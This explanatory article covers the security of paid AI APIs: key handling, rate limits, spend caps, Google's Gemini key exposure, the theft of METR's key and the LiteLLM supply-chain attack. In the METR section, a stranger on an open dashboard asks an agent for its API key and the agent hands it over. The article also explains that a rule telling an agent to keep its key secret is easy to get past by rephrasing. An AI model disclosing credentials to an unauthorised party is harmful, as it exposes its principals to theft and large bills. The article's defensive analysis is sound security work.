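# Safety and governance of paid AI APIs

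## How a paid AI API works

An application programming interface (API) lets one program send requests to another. Companies such as OpenAI, Google and Anthropic use APIs to sell access to their AI models. The model, a file of many billions of numbers called weights or parameters, stays on the computers of the company that runs it (the provider). The customer (whoever holds and pays for the account) writes a program that sends text to those computers and gets text back. Many customers build products on top of the model, such as a tutoring app or a tool that summarises contracts. The people who use these products are called end users, and they may never learn which company's model produced the answers.

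Every request passes through the provider's machines, so the provider can count requests, refuse them and usually read them. But it can't see the programs that send them, and it has a fraction of a second to decide whom it is serving and who will pay.

### One request from start to finish

When a pupil types a question about fractions into a tutoring app, the app's server writes a message containing a model's name, the question, some instructions on how to answer and a limit on the answer's length. The server puts the API key at the top of the message. This key is a long secret string that the provider uses to identify which account to serve and bill.

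The provider first checks the key and returns an error if it has expired. If the key is valid, the provider checks whether the account has exceeded its limits on requests per minute, text per minute, or monthly spending. If it has, the provider returns a different error, number 429, without running the model. Otherwise, the model reads the input and writes its answer piece by piece.

Those pieces are tokens, the units by which providers measure and bill text. A token comes to about four characters, or three quarters of an English word, by the estimate in Anthropic's *Pricing*. The provider counts the tokens that went in and the tokens that came out, multiplies each count by its own rate and OpenAI, like its competitors, adds up the results. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 costs $4 per million input tokens and $20 per million output tokens. A request with 105 tokens in and 239 out, the counts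 in one of Anthropic's sample records, therefore costs

(105 × $4 + 239 × $20) / 1,000,000 = $0.0052,

or about half a cent. Most of that is output, which costs five times as much per token as input.

Prices vary a lot around this figure. On OpenAI's price list for its GPT-6 models, the largest, Astra, costs a hundred times as much per token as the smallest, Luna. OpenAI also doubles the input rate for very long requests, which Anthropic doesn't do on its recent models. Both companies discount text that they have processed recently and kept in a cache, since many applications send the same long instructions with every question.

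The provider may also log the exchange, unless the customer has a zero data retention arrangement, under which the provider stores neither requests nor answers after serving them. The provider then deducts the cost from the customer's prepaid credit or adds it to an invoice. No person takes part on the provider's side, and the API key is the only evidence of who sent the request.

### What a key proves

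An API key lets anyone who holds it use the API on the owner's account, which is why Anthropic's *API Key Best Practices* compares it to a credit card number. OpenAI's *Best practices for API key safety* warns that a stranger with the key could run up unexpected charges, cause data loss, and interrupt the owner's service by using up the monthly quota.

Website logins are often better protected than API keys. A user enters a password and then a code from their phone, so a thief who copies the password still needs the phone. A server sending requests unattended can't use this second step, so the key alone has to authenticate it. The key also has to be stored where the program can read it, so copies tend to end up in configuration files, deployment tools and several engineers' laptops.

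Developers sometimes leak API keys by publishing code that still contains them, which Anthropic counts among the most frequent causes of leaks. GitHub, the largest host of public code, scans for these keys and notifies Anthropic, which automatically deactivates them. Other developers put the key in a web page or phone app, where anyone with a little skill can read it. Google long issued keys that customers were free to publish, which became a problem when those keys began to give access to its Gemini models. Anthropic's *Authentication* explains that Anthropic rejects requests sent directly from a browser unless the developer adds a header with the word "dangerous" in its name. The safe design is to keep the key on the customer's own server and have the app call that server.

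Customers can also make a stolen key less useful. They can restrict each key to one compartment of the account, which Anthropic calls a workspace and OpenAI a project. They can tell the provider to accept requests only from listed internet addresses, so a valid key fails if used from anywhere else. They can also give a key an expiry date. Anthropic requires customers to choose a lifetime when they create a key, from three hours to "never".

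A more thorough remedy is to stop storing keys at all. Both companies offer workload identity federation, a clumsy name for a fairly simple exchange:

1. The customer's program runs on a cloud service such as Amazon's, which already knows which program it is. The cloud service issues a signed statement to that effect, valid for a short time.
2. The program sends the statement to the AI provider.
3. The provider checks the signature and compares the contents with rules that the customer's administrator set up beforehand. OpenAI's *Workload identity federation* gives the example of a rule that accepts only programs from one code repository, and only from its main branch.
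4. If everything matches, the provider returns a short-lived credential, and the program uses it in place of a key.

Anthropic's *Workload Identity Federation* says these credentials expire "in minutes rather than never", but the one in OpenAI's worked example lasts an hour, and AWS, Amazon's cloud business, describes a related kind of short-term key for Claude that lasts twelve hours by default. A thief who copies one can still use it until it expires. Anthropic also points out that a long-lived secret one step earlier in the chain can undo the benefit. Someone who steals a permanent cloud password that can produce signed statements can keep getting new credentials for as long as that password works.

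A short-lived credential and a key tied to a named service identity protect against different things. Anthropic's older keys belong to a workspace, so they keep working after the employee who made them has left. Its newer keys belong either to a person or to a service account, which is an identity that an administrator creates for a program. When the administrator removes the identity, the key stops working. But a service account's key is still a fixed string that works for anyone who steals it. Tying the key to a named account lets the customer trace an odd bill to one program and shut off only that program. Federation gives customers both protections, because each short-lived credential acts for a particular service account. Anthropic's *Secure access to the Claude Platform with Workload Identity Federation* describes an audit log that records every exchange and request under that account.

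### Rate limits and the token bucket

A rate limit caps the number of requests or tokens in a given time. OpenAI says it uses rate limits to stop anyone from flooding the service, to share it fairly among customers and to manage the load on its servers. Rate limits also slow thieves down, although OpenAI doesn't list catching them as a reason.

Anthropic enforces its limits with the token-bucket algorithm, according to Anthropic's *Rate limits*. The "tokens" in the bucket are permits to make requests, not units of text. The bucket holds at most B permits and refills at a steady rate of r permits per second. Each request takes one permit, and if the bucket is empty, the provider refuses the request.

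In this example, a bucket holds up to 10 permits, refills at one per second, and starts full. The customer's program sends 15 requests at once. Ten go through and five fail. Four seconds later the bucket holds four permits, so if the program retries the five failed requests, four succeed and the last has to wait another second. If the program then sends nothing for an hour, the bucket fills to 10 and stops, so the customer can't save up an hour's worth of permits for a later burst. In any stretch of T seconds, at most B + rT requests can get through, where B is the bucket's capacity and r is the number of permits added per second. Here that allows 70 requests in the first minute and 60 a minute after that if the program keeps sending requests as fast as it can.

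The simpler alternative is to count requests per clock minute and reset the counter when the minute ends. A customer with a limit of 60 could then send 60 requests in the last second of one minute and 60 more in the first second of the next. The bucket prevents this, and the size of the burst it allows depends on B. Anthropic warns that it may enforce a limit of 60 requests per minute as one request per second, which leaves almost no room for bursts.

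The same method works for text if each request takes as many permits as it has text tokens. Anthropic sets separate per-minute limits on requests, input tokens and output tokens. It estimates the input tokens when a request arrives, corrects the estimate while processing the request, and counts output tokens as the model writes. OpenAI also limits requests and tokens, and customers have to stop at whichever limit they reach first.

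These limits apply to the customer's whole organisation, or to a project or workspace within it, not to each end user. One abusive user of the tutoring app, or a stranger with a copy of the key, can therefore use up the allowance that all the pupils share. OpenAI advises customers to set their own limits on individual users, with a hard cap or a manual review for anyone who exceeds them.

An account's limits depend on its usage tier. OpenAI moves an organisation up a tier automatically once it has bought enough credit. Anthropic looks at usage history and account standing, and it may start new customers on especially low limits, which it describes as part of its defence against fraud. Low starting limits are a sensible defence against someone who opens new accounts with stolen credit cards. They help much less against someone who steals a key from an established company, since that key comes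 with the company's high limits.

### Why a rate limit is not a budget

A limit on requests is a poor guide to cost, because requests differ so much in size. The half-cent request above is small. Recent Claude models accept up to a million tokens at once, and 900,000 tokens of input alone cost $3.60 on Opus 5.5. If the only limit were 60 requests a minute, a customer would spend about 31 cents a minute sending the small requests and $216 a minute sending the large ones.

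Token limits narrow that gap. Anthropic's lowest standard tier limits Opus 5.5 to two million input tokens and 400,000 output tokens per minute, so only about two of those huge requests fit into a minute. At the base prices, a program that used both allowances in full would cost $8 a minute for input and another $8 for output, or $960 an hour and about $23,000 a day. (The true maximum is a bit higher, because text that the model reads from the cache doesn't count toward the input limit, but the customer still pays for it.) Because the allowances keep refilling while the program runs, a rate limit caps how fast it can spend money but not the total it can spend.

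To limit total spending, a customer needs a spend cap, an amount at which the provider stops serving requests. OpenAI's *Spend limits* says that alerts send a notification and "API traffic continues", while a hard limit makes further requests fail. The hard limit doesn't take effect instantly, so the bill can slightly exceed it. OpenAI did not always offer customers a hard limit. In *How to Set Billing Limits and Restrict Model Usage for a Project*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, a user complained that the monthly "budget" then available only triggered alerts, and that OpenAI kept processing requests after the money ran out.

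Anthropic sets a monthly spending cap for each standard tier. The lowest is $500, which would last about half an hour at $16 a minute. Customers can set a lower cap themselves. Prepaid credit also limits spending, unless the customer has turned on automatic reloading, which charges the card on file whenever the balance runs low.

Spending caps can block legitimate use, which probably explains why many customers leave them off. When an account reaches its cap, the provider can't tell the owner's requests from a thief's, so it refuses both. The tutoring app stops working, possibly until the first of next month, unless someone notices and raises the limit. A company that relies on the app for income may well prefer an alert to a cap, even if that means a large bill.

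### The contract behind the key

Before sending a request, a customer accepts the provider's terms of service, a contract that includes a usage policy listing what customers may not do with the model. Under Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service*, customers may not resell access without approval, reverse-engineer the service or use it to train competing models. If Anthropic asks, they must also help it verify who they are and what they use the service for. A 2025 version of OpenAI's services agreement banned buying or selling API keys, bypassing rate limits and, with some exceptions, using outputs to build competing models.

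The contract also makes Anthropic's customers responsible for all activity under their accounts and for the resulting fees, and those clauses make no exception for a stolen key. Customers must promptly report a compromised account. Any waiver of the fees depends on Anthropic's goodwill or on negotiation.

A provider's quickest response to a customer who breaks the rules is to suspend access. Anthropic can do this as soon as it "reasonably believes" that the customer or one of the customer's end users has violated the usage policy or the ban on reselling and copying. It must make reasonable efforts to notify the customer but doesn't have to compensate them for the interruption. Ending the contract over a serious breach requires 30 days' notice, during which the customer may fix the problem. If a third party sues Anthropic over a customer's forbidden use, the customer must defend the company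 and pay the judgment.

It is harder for the provider to recover money for its own losses. Anthropic's terms exclude damages for lost profits on both sides and limit most other claims to the fees the customer paid over the previous twelve months. Read literally, the terms would provide little compensation if a competitor spent a modest sum on API access and used it to build a good imitation of the model, since the provider's main loss would be future business. Anthropic can still ask a court to order the competitor to stop. The contract also binds only people who agreed to it, so if a thief uses someone else's key, the provider can cut off the victim's account but must rely on other law to pursue the thief.

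### From private beta to open sign-up

OpenAI controlled access to its API much more tightly at first. The company had withheld an earlier text generator, GPT-2, for fear of misuse. When it launched the API in June 2020, with models from its GPT-3 family, it admitted only selected customers to a private beta (OpenAI, 2020). The beta was free for the first two months, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI to sell its headline-grabbing text generator as an API* (2020). OpenAI reviewed every application before it could go live, asking how open-ended it was, who its end users were and how the developer would deal with misuse. It was most wary of products that let people generate large amounts of text from any prompt.

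OpenAI was founded to benefit everyone, so critics could fairly ask why it sold access to its models instead of publishing the weights. It gave three reasons. Sales would pay for its research. The models were so large that few organisations could have run them anyway. And an API let it respond to misuse by changing or withdrawing access, whereas nobody can recall a model once others have downloaded it. The second reason has weakened as smaller models have improved. Only the third is about safety. It is a valid reason, but it depends on the provider noticing the misuse and knowing which account to close.

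Demand soon grew despite the reviews. OpenAI (2020) reported tens of thousands of applications for access by September. VentureBeat's *OpenAI makes GPT-3 generally available through its API* reports that by March 2021 developers had built GPT-3 into more than 300 apps, which together produced 4.5 billion words a day. In November 2021 OpenAI (2021) dropped the waiting list, so developers in supported countries could sign up and start at once. It attributed the change to progress on safeguards, including models that followed instructions better, a free content filter and its own monitoring for misuse. Axios' *OpenAI's GPT-3 gets a little bit more open* (2021) interpreted the decision as a sign that OpenAI thought it could monitor the model well enough. At that point, OpenAI still reviewed apps before they launched.

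For most models today, how much access customers get depends on their payment history and no longer on their purpose. OpenAI has also become more open to publishing weights. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said in January 2025 that the company had been "on the wrong side of history" on the question, and that spring it was planning an open-weight model, which customers could download and run themselves (Fortune, 2025). OpenAI has not published the weights of its strongest models, which customers still use through the API.

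Because sign-up is open, providers find most abuse only after it has started. Abuse takes three main forms. Some people steal access through other people's keys or cloud accounts, then use it or resell it. Others copy models, either by training their own on the answers or by using the answers to calculate parts of the original. Some customers use a model to cause harm through accounts they opened themselves, with valid keys.

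## Google's public keys that began to open Gemini

Some thieves used API keys that customers had published on Google's instructions. For more than a decade, Google told developers that its API keys were not secrets and could appear in the code of a public web page. Google then began to sell access to its Gemini models through an API that accepted those same keys. Joe Leon of Truffle Security, a company that makes software for finding leaked keys, described the flaw in February 2026 in *Google API Keys Weren't Secrets. But then Gemini Changed the Rules*.

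### How a map key became a Gemini key

Google Cloud sorts a customer's work into projects. Each project has its own bill, API keys and list of Google services that the customer has switched on. The keys all begin with AIza, whichever service they are for. By default, a new key worked for every service in its project, including any that the customer switched on later.

This did little harm while the keys were used mainly for services like Google Maps. A visitor's browser has to send the key to load a map, so anyone can read it in the page's source. Google used the key to identify which project to bill, not to protect private data. Its security checklist for Firebase, a set of app-building tools, still stated in February 2026 that keys for Firebase services "are not secret".

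Gemini changed what such a key was worth. Take a chain of shops with a branch finder on its website:

1. A web developer creates a key for Google Maps, leaves it on the default setting and pastes it into the branch finder's page, as the Maps documentation instructs.
2. Three years later, a colleague wants to try out an AI feature and switches on the Gemini API in the same project.
3. Google now accepts the old key for Gemini too. The key itself hasn't changed, and Google doesn't warn anyone. The colleague may not even know that the key exists.
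4. A stranger opens the branch finder, copies the key from the page's source and sends Google a one-line request for the files that the project has stored through Gemini. Google returns the list.

Leon classes this as privilege escalation, the security term for gaining powers that nobody meant to grant, rather than as a misconfiguration, which would mean that the customer had set something up wrongly. Leon's reason is that the key was harmless when the developer published it and became dangerous later without the developer doing anything.

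A stranger with such a key could read documents and data that the owner had uploaded to Gemini or kept in its cache. They could also use up the project's quota, which would stop the owner's AI features from working, or run the models at the owner's expense, which Leon estimates could cost thousands of dollars a day.

### The scans

To find out how common the problem was, Truffle Security searched the November 2025 edition of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. That edition covers 2.29 billion pages, according to PPC Land (2026), an advertising news site. The company found 2,863 working keys that could open Gemini. Their owners included large financial institutions, recruiting firms and security companies.

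The software developer Simon Willison (2026) notes that Truffle verified the keys by requesting Gemini's list of available models. This respected the owners' privacy, since the list contains nothing private, but it meant the study couldn't show how many of these projects held sensitive files or how many of the keys thieves had already found. Common Crawl covers only part of the web, so the number of exposed keys was almost certainly higher than 2,863.

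Several of the keys belonged to Google. One was in the source of a public website for a Google product, and copies in the Internet Archive showed that it had been there since at least February 2023, before the Gemini API existed. Nothing on the page used generative AI. Truffle successfully used the key to request the API's list of models. Google had confirmed that its rules allowed outside researchers to run this test.

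Anyone can also find Google keys in Android apps by unpacking the apps with free tools and searching their code for strings that begin with AIza. PPC Land reported that the mobile security firm Quokka scanned 250,000 apps and found Google keys in 39.5% of them, or nearly 99,000 apps, with more than 35,000 different keys in total. But Quokka counted Google keys of every kind, whereas Truffle counted only keys that opened Gemini. Many of the keys Quokka found may have belonged to projects where nobody had switched Gemini on.

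### Google's response to the report

Truffle reported the flaw to Google on 21 November 2025. Four days later Google replied that the behaviour was intended. Truffle objected, and on 1 December it sent examples from Google's own websites. These examples got much more attention inside the company. The next day Google changed the report's category from "Customer Issue" to "Bug", raised its severity and asked for the full list of keys.

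By 12 December Google had begun to block the listed keys from Gemini and had promised to fix the underlying cause before Truffle went public. Truffle had allowed 90 days, a common period in security research, and Google was still working on the fix when they ran out on 19 February 2026. Truffle published a few days later, before the fix was finished. Leon credited Google with eventually taking the problem seriously and with extending its automatic search for leaked keys to cover the ones in the report.

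Google could block those keys from Gemini without breaking the maps that used them. But this protected only the owners of keys that Truffle or Google had found. Other owners still had to notice the news and check their own projects.

### The bills that developers reported

In the best-known case, a developer said on Reddit that an account that normally spent $180 a month had run up $82,314 in charges in 48 hours. Truffle Security's *Google Fixes the Gemini API Key Privilege Escalation Issue* (2026) groups this case with keys that attackers copied from public web pages. But the post, as PPC Land cites it, mentions only a "stolen Gemini API key", so the thief may have obtained the key another way.

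Another developer's account matches the flaw more closely. *Firebase Project Incurs €54,000+ in Unexpected Gemini API Charges*, by a user called zanbezi, describes an existing Firebase project with a browser key that had no limits on which services it could open. After zanbezi switched on Firebase AI Logic, which lets apps call Gemini, the project ran up more than €54,000 in charges within 13 hours.

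Truffle Security also heard from a small-business owner in Canada with a $10,000 bill and from a developer who said an attacker had run up a million dollars in charges. It repeats both accounts as the victims gave them. Truffle makes a tool that finds leaked keys, so it has some interest in alarming stories. Still, the sums are believable, because a rate limit doesn't cap total spending and these owners had no reason to check a map key for AI charges.

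### The new keys and the September deadline

Google tightened the rules in stages. On 7 May 2026, it began blocking unrestricted keys that had long been dormant. It also began requiring customers who create a key in the Cloud console to choose at least one service the key can access. From 19 June, the Gemini API rejected every unrestricted key, as Google announced on its developer forum.

The June change was well targeted because Google refused old unrestricted keys only for Gemini. A branch finder using one could still show its map. Customers who used such a key to call Gemini had to restrict it to that service or create a new one. Switching on Gemini no longer gave an old map key access to it.

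Customers could still give a public key access to Gemini on purpose. Google went on accepting older keys, which it calls standard keys, if the customer had explicitly listed Gemini among their permitted services. *Is the Google API key (AIza...) in your frontend safe?* (2026), from the small security vendor Abbi Labs, warns that AI coding tools asked to add an AI feature sometimes reuse the public Firebase key already in the code and add Gemini to its permitted services. Abbi Labs also warns developers whose Gemini calls stopped working in June not to fix them by giving a public key more access.

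Google planned to close this gap in September 2026 by refusing all standard keys for Gemini. Customers would have to use authorization keys, or auth keys, instead. Google binds each auth key to a service account and handles requests made with the key under that account's identity. It limits auth keys to Gemini by default and says it can cut off leaked ones quickly. Auth keys start with AQ instead of AIza, so developers and scanning programs can tell secret keys from public ones. Truffle had criticised Google for using one format for both. Since late May, AI Studio, Google's website for building with Gemini, has issued only auth keys.

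The September cut-off doesn't appear to have happened. Google removed the notice about it from two documentation pages around 26 September, with no new date in the log entry, according to TechDevNotes, a site that tracks such changes. In a guide updated on 29 November, Abbi Labs still says that Gemini rejects only unrestricted standard keys. Google seems to have postponed or dropped the last step, so whether public and secret keys are kept separate depends on each customer's settings.

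Trouble with the new keys may have contributed. In the forum thread *AQ. prefix API key returns 401*, a developer reported that Gemini rejected auth keys sent through Google's own Python library. In *Account only issues AQ. prefix keys*, a paying customer reported a similar failure after sending the key directly to Gemini in the header Google's documentation recommends. Both asked for an old-style key back. In the thread *Account restricted to AQ. keys requesting AIza key restoration*, Google's staff answered such requests by saying that AI Studio would now generate only auth keys, and asked developers to report incompatible tools through a form.

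One user suggested in *Account restricted to AQ. prefix keys* that older versions of some coding tools reject any key that isn't in the AIza format. That would explain why a website plug-in's settings page wouldn't accept an AQ key, as teamgrifasi (2026) reported in the support ticket *4AI Community*. It doesn't explain why Gemini itself rejected such keys.

### Default settings and customers' choices

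Google first treated the exposure as the customer's problem, and that position has some merit. In the Maps documentation, Google told developers to publish the key but also reminded them to restrict it before using it in production. The console showed a warning about unauthorised use. A customer who had limited the key to Maps was safe from this flaw, even if a colleague later enabled Gemini.

But a customer who followed the advice to restrict a key could still choose a restriction that didn't help. For a public map, the natural choice is to accept requests only from the company's own website. Google checks this by reading the referrer, a line in the request where the browser gives the page's address. A thief's script can put any address there. PPC Land mentions a claim that someone reported this weakness to Google in 2024 and that Google closed the report without a fix. To stop the key from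 working with Gemini, the customer needed the other kind of restriction, which limits the services a key can open.

The customer also had to decide whether to restrict a key before anyone could have known the full risk. A developer who left a key unrestricted in 2022 was risking some misuse of map services. Google increased that risk later, when it let the same key read files and run expensive models. The colleague who switched on Gemini had no particular reason to think about the old map key. Google could see both the key and the new service, and it could have shown a warning when Gemini was switched on or excluded existing keys until the owner added them.

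So most of the fault lies with Google. Its default gave every key as much access as possible, and it then extended that access to keys that were already public. Google's own teams had published affected keys, so it is hard to argue that ordinary customers should have known better. Google's default cost some customers tens of thousands of dollars, whereas a default that limited each key to the service it was made for would have required only a few clicks from customers who needed more access.

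Customers are more to blame when they put a key in a web page so that the page can call Gemini. Google now tells developers to treat a Gemini key like a password and to keep it out of web and mobile apps, and old advice about Maps doesn't excuse ignoring that. But Google's advice was inconsistent at first. When Truffle published its findings, the Firebase checklist still described keys as safe to embed, with no exception for projects that used Gemini.

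### What an auth key leaves open

If a developer pastes an auth key into a public page, a stranger can copy it and use Gemini just as before. The stranger can't use the key for Maps, but the account holder still pays for the Gemini use. An auth key also doesn't limit how much the stranger can spend. Google's separate spend caps do that.

Many small developers would rather not run a server to hold the key, so Google has also built a way for apps to call Gemini directly. Firebase's App Check tests whether a request comes from a genuine copy of the app, using services such as Apple's App Attest and Google's Play Integrity. This is a better solution than any kind of key for an app that anyone can unpack. Google began requiring the check for Firebase AI Logic on 2 November 2026, although developers could postpone it until 21 January 2027, according to Firerun's *Firebase Blocks AI Logic Apps Without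 App Check on Nov. 2* (2026). Once the check is on, copies installed before the app had App Check lose their AI features. Since late October, Android apps made in AI Studio have included App Check and had no API key in their code, according to Firerun's *Google AI Studio Now Wires App Check Into Android Gemini Apps* (2026).

Owners who discover a theft also need the key to stop working at once, and auth keys stop much sooner than standard keys. The security firm Aikido created standard keys, deleted them and kept sending requests with them. Google went on accepting the keys for a median of about 16 minutes, with a range from nearly 8 to almost 23, as CyberInsider reported. Google declined to fix this delay. A deleted auth key stops working in about a minute, according to HackingPassion, and the keys that service accounts use elsewhere in Google Cloud stop in about five seconds, according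 to PPC Land. At the rate that zanbezi described, 16 minutes of use would cost about €1,100 and one minute about €70.

A service account should also make a theft easier to trace, but Google notes that requests made with auth keys don't appear in its usage figures for service accounts. To spot a sudden jump in traffic, an owner has to check the billing logs and the Gemini API's own usage records instead.

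Automatic blocking depends on Google finding the leak. Zuplo, which sells API management software, quotes Google as saying that it has "already implemented proactive measures to detect and block leaked API keys". That can work well for keys on public websites, where a scanner can read the same page as a thief. But if someone copies a key from an engineer's laptop or a private server and uses it quietly, Google has no public copy to find, and the thief's requests look like ordinary ones from a paying customer.

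## The theft of METR's key

In March 2026, someone stole an API key from METR, a non-profit that tests how capable and dangerous AI models are. METR had never published the key. The thief used it for three weeks and consumed about $600,000 worth of credits, which the model's developer had given METR for free. METR (2026) described the theft on 31 August in unusual detail for a victim, and many customers could make the same mistakes it did.

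### How the thief got the key

A METR researcher was running AI agents on a personal server rented from Amazon. An agent is a model that a program calls repeatedly, letting the model run commands and read files until it finishes a task. The researcher had built a web dashboard for directing the agents and put it on the public internet behind a Google login. The server also held a key to METR's general account for publicly available models.

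The researcher had "vibe-coded" the dashboard, letting an AI write the code. When the login check broke, the app let everyone in instead of no one, a flaw engineers call failing open. The researcher received no warning, and the dashboard stayed open to strangers for several days.

METR suspects that the thief found the dashboard by searching public logs of new website certificates. A site needs a certificate to offer encrypted connections, and anyone can search the logs for names that suggest an AI project. The thief then asked an agent for its API key, and the agent disclosed it. The thief also added a login credential to the server, which would have let them back in even after the researcher fixed the dashboard.

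Telling an agent to keep its key secret is a weak defence, because a stranger who can give it instructions can keep rephrasing requests for the key or have the agent run a command that prints it. It is safer to keep the key away from the agent and have a separate program add it to each request after the request leaves the agent's machine. With this setup, a stranger on the open dashboard could still have made the agents waste METR's credits, but only until someone closed the dashboard.

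### Three weeks of unnoticed use

The thief used about $28,600 worth of credits a day on average. METR gives three reasons for not noticing.

METR's own API use was heavy and erratic. Large evaluations consume enormous numbers of tokens, and tests of unreleased models produce so many spurious errors that staff had learned to ignore them.

METR's internal dashboard also didn't show rate-limited requests to some of the staff who used it. A thief running a key at full speed can use up the account's rate limit, so a rise in refused requests can be an early sign of theft.

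Finally, METR wasn't paying. It had no growing bill to question, no prepaid balance to run out and, at the time, no way to set a spending limit on that kind of key. This reason probably mattered most, since a spending limit works even when nobody is watching, while a monthly bill might have arrived too late to help much.

### What METR changed

Once METR's staff realised that the extra use didn't come from an evaluation, they traced it to the researcher's server. They shut the server down, replaced every credential on it, revoked the researcher's access and wiped the researcher's laptop. They also told the developer whose credits the thief had used. Calif, a security consultancy, checked METR's findings. METR found no sign that the thief had taken anything other than the key.

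METR then tightened its rules on putting its credentials on outside machines and began reviewing the security of researchers' apps before they go online. It reduced false alarms, added spend alerts to keys where it could and set up monitoring for unusual use. It also made its credentials expire sooner and hired a security lead. The spend alerts are the weakest of these measures because they don't stop the spending.

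The damage would have been worse if the server had held a different key. METR sorts its data and credentials into four classes, from least to most sensitive:

| Class | Data | Keys |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1. Published | Results and transcripts that METR has put online | None |
| 2. Generic model access | Unpublished results and outputs that involve only public models | Keys for public models |
| 3. Sensitive model access | Results and outputs from private models, or ones that include a model's hidden reasoning | Keys for unreleased models, for hidden reasoning or for models without their usual safeguards |
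| 4. Highly sensitive information | Business secrets, such as model designs, training methods and release dates | None listed |

METR lets researchers work fairly freely with the first two classes and keeps the other two behind internal barriers. The stolen key was in class 2, and the researcher had no access to higher classes. A thief with a class 3 key might have used a model whose developer had switched off its safeguards to cause harm that a refund could not undo.

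The ranking suits an organisation that holds other companies' secrets, but it leaves out money. METR allowed looser handling of a class 2 key, yet that key gave the thief $600,000 worth of credits. A customer that pays its own bills should also rank keys by how much a thief could spend with them.

Sorting also fails when someone puts data in the wrong class. In May 2026, attackers spent some time probing METR's public systems, making heavy use of AI agents. They may have wanted access to the most advanced models. Around the same time, METR had accidentally let people query an internal database through a public website. The database was supposed to hold only class 2 data but also contained some from class 3. An independent researcher reported the bug, and METR found no evidence that the attackers had exploited it.

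### Keys in public code

The person who stole METR's key had to find a badly protected server, but many keys are easier to get. GitGuardian, a company that searches code for leaked credentials, reports in *The State of Secrets Sprawl 2026* (2026) that it found 1,275,105 leaked secrets for AI services in 2025, 81% more than in 2024. Leaked secrets of all kinds on public GitHub rose 34%, to 28.6 million.

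The number of public commits (saved changes to a project) also grew by 43%, so per commit, leaks of all kinds fell by about 6% while leaks of AI secrets rose by about 27%. More developers now have AI keys, and GitGuardian adds that keys from newer AI companies are more likely to get past the GitHub filter that blocks recognised secrets before publication.

Coding agents may be part of the cause. GitGuardian found that 3.2% of commits made with Anthropic's Claude Code leaked a secret, against 1.5% of commits generally, according to the developer news site daily.dev (2026). This doesn't prove that the agent caused the leaks, because beginners may both rely more on agents and know less about keys. GitGuardian also reports that more than half of the developers active on GitHub in 2025 made their first commit that year.

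Agents also need configuration files to reach other tools, and developers often paste keys straight into them. GitGuardian found 24,008 secrets in configuration files for the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard. Even an agent's logs can contain keys. OECD's *Flaw in Major AI APIs Exposes Hidden Reasoning and Sensitive Data* (2026), an AI-written entry in an incident database, reports that researchers found weaker models could recover API keys and passwords from the encrypted reasoning in publicly posted logs.

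### Storing keys and separating their uses

A secrets manager is a service that stores keys in encrypted form and supplies them to a program when it runs. The code contains only the name of the key, so a developer who publishes the code by mistake does not expose the key itself. The customer can also see which programs and people have fetched each key.

Thieves already know where to look for keys stored in ordinary files. In *Somebody Is Hunting For Your AI API Keys*, the security researcher hrbrmstr (2026) describes planting fake Amazon cloud credentials on decoy servers. Over six days, one operator took 53 of them and tried each one on Amazon's AI service within ten seconds of stealing it. The operator's script also requested the files where programs such as Claude Code and the code editor Cursor keep their settings. A secrets manager would defeat a search like this, but it can't protect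 a key from malicious software on the machine where a program is using it.

Customers should also create a separate key for each use. If a tutoring app and a researcher's experiment share one, the owner can't tell which of them leaked it, and revoking it stops both. Separate keys also make a theft easier to see. An extra $28,600 a day may disappear in the total for a large organisation, but it stands out on a key meant for one small project. (Keys can also be limited in what they open, as Google's map keys should have been.)

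This matters even more when a customer gives a key to another company's software. In October, Laurente-Ticong (2026) reported in *OpenCode Breach Puts OpenAI, Anthropic API Keys at Risk* that a breach of the online console of OpenCode, a coding agent, affected 1.4% of the console's users and may have exposed their AI keys. The next month, the workspace app Notion reported exposed keys for outside services after a breach at the AI company Fireworks, according to *Notion Breach Fallout* (Gonzales, 2026).

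In October 2026, an intruder stole 29 OpenAI and Anthropic keys belonging to Comet, which makes Opik, a tool for testing AI applications. According to *Your AI Evaluator Holds Keys Worth Stealing* (Brinsa, 2026), the intruder started with a key to an inactive Comet account and then exploited a flaw in Opik's settings. Comet hasn't explained the exact method, but its fix suggests that the intruder changed the AI provider's address while leaving the saved key in place, so that Opik sent the key to the intruder's server. Opik now makes users re-enter the key whenever they change the address.

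An AI provider noticed unusual activity and alerted Comet to the theft there, but METR had to discover the theft of its key itself. Customers can't count on the provider to notice a theft, particularly when their normal use is as irregular as METR's. Brinsa advises giving each such tool its own key, which the customer can revoke without shutting down anything else.

### Replacing keys and limiting where they work

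Rotation means replacing keys regularly. The customer creates a new key, switches the program to it and then disables the old one. This limits how long a thief can use a stolen key if nobody notices the theft. If a customer rotates a key every 30 days, a thief who copies it at a random moment can use it for 15 days on average. Without rotation or an expiry date, the key may work for years. According to daily.dev's summary, 64% of the valid secrets that GitGuardian found leaked in 2022 still worked in 2026.

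Rotating the key wouldn't necessarily have stopped the thief, who had a way back into METR's server and could have copied each new key from it. After a theft, the owner has to clean or replace the server before installing a new key.

Short-lived credentials, such as those that workload identity federation provides, offer more protection. PyPI, the public library of Python packages, recommends them to people who publish there. PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) explains that a thief can save a long-lived credential and use it much later, without the owner ever detecting the theft. With a short-lived one, the thief has to act at once, and the owner doesn't have to remember to replace it. Thieves who act within ten seconds can still do some damage, but at the average rate at which METR's thief spent money, the theft of a credential that lasts an hour would cost the owner about $1,200, assuming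 the thief can't steal another.

A key restricted to the customer's own internet addresses does not work from a thief's computer. METR's thief could have got around such a restriction by sending requests through the researcher's server, though that would have taken longer to set up and left more traces on the server. The restriction is awkward for researchers who work from changing locations, which may be why people skip it.

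### The LiteLLM compromise

A gateway can take over much of this work. It holds the provider's keys and gives each application a separate key that works only at the gateway, so the provider's keys never reach an engineer's laptop. The customer can cut off one application or give it a budget. A gateway could have solved METR's third problem, because METR could have counted the tokens itself and stopped forwarding requests even if the developer offered no spending limit.

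But a thief who breaks into the gateway may get every key at once. LiteLLM, a popular open-source gateway, connects to more than 100 model providers and can hold a key for each. In the same month as METR's theft, attackers published malicious versions of it on PyPI. LiteLLM's chief executive and chief technology officer, Dholakia and Jaff (2026), in *Security Townhall Updates*, trace the attack to their own release system:

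1. The system ran Trivy, a program that checks software for security problems, without fixing which version to use. Attackers had already compromised Trivy, so the system ran a malicious copy.
2. Every step of the release process shared one environment, which also held LiteLLM's long-lived publishing credentials. The malicious scanner could read them.
3. On 24 March 2026 the attackers used those credentials to upload version 1.82.7 straight to PyPI, followed by 1.82.8. They didn't change the public source code, so reading it wouldn't have revealed the problem.

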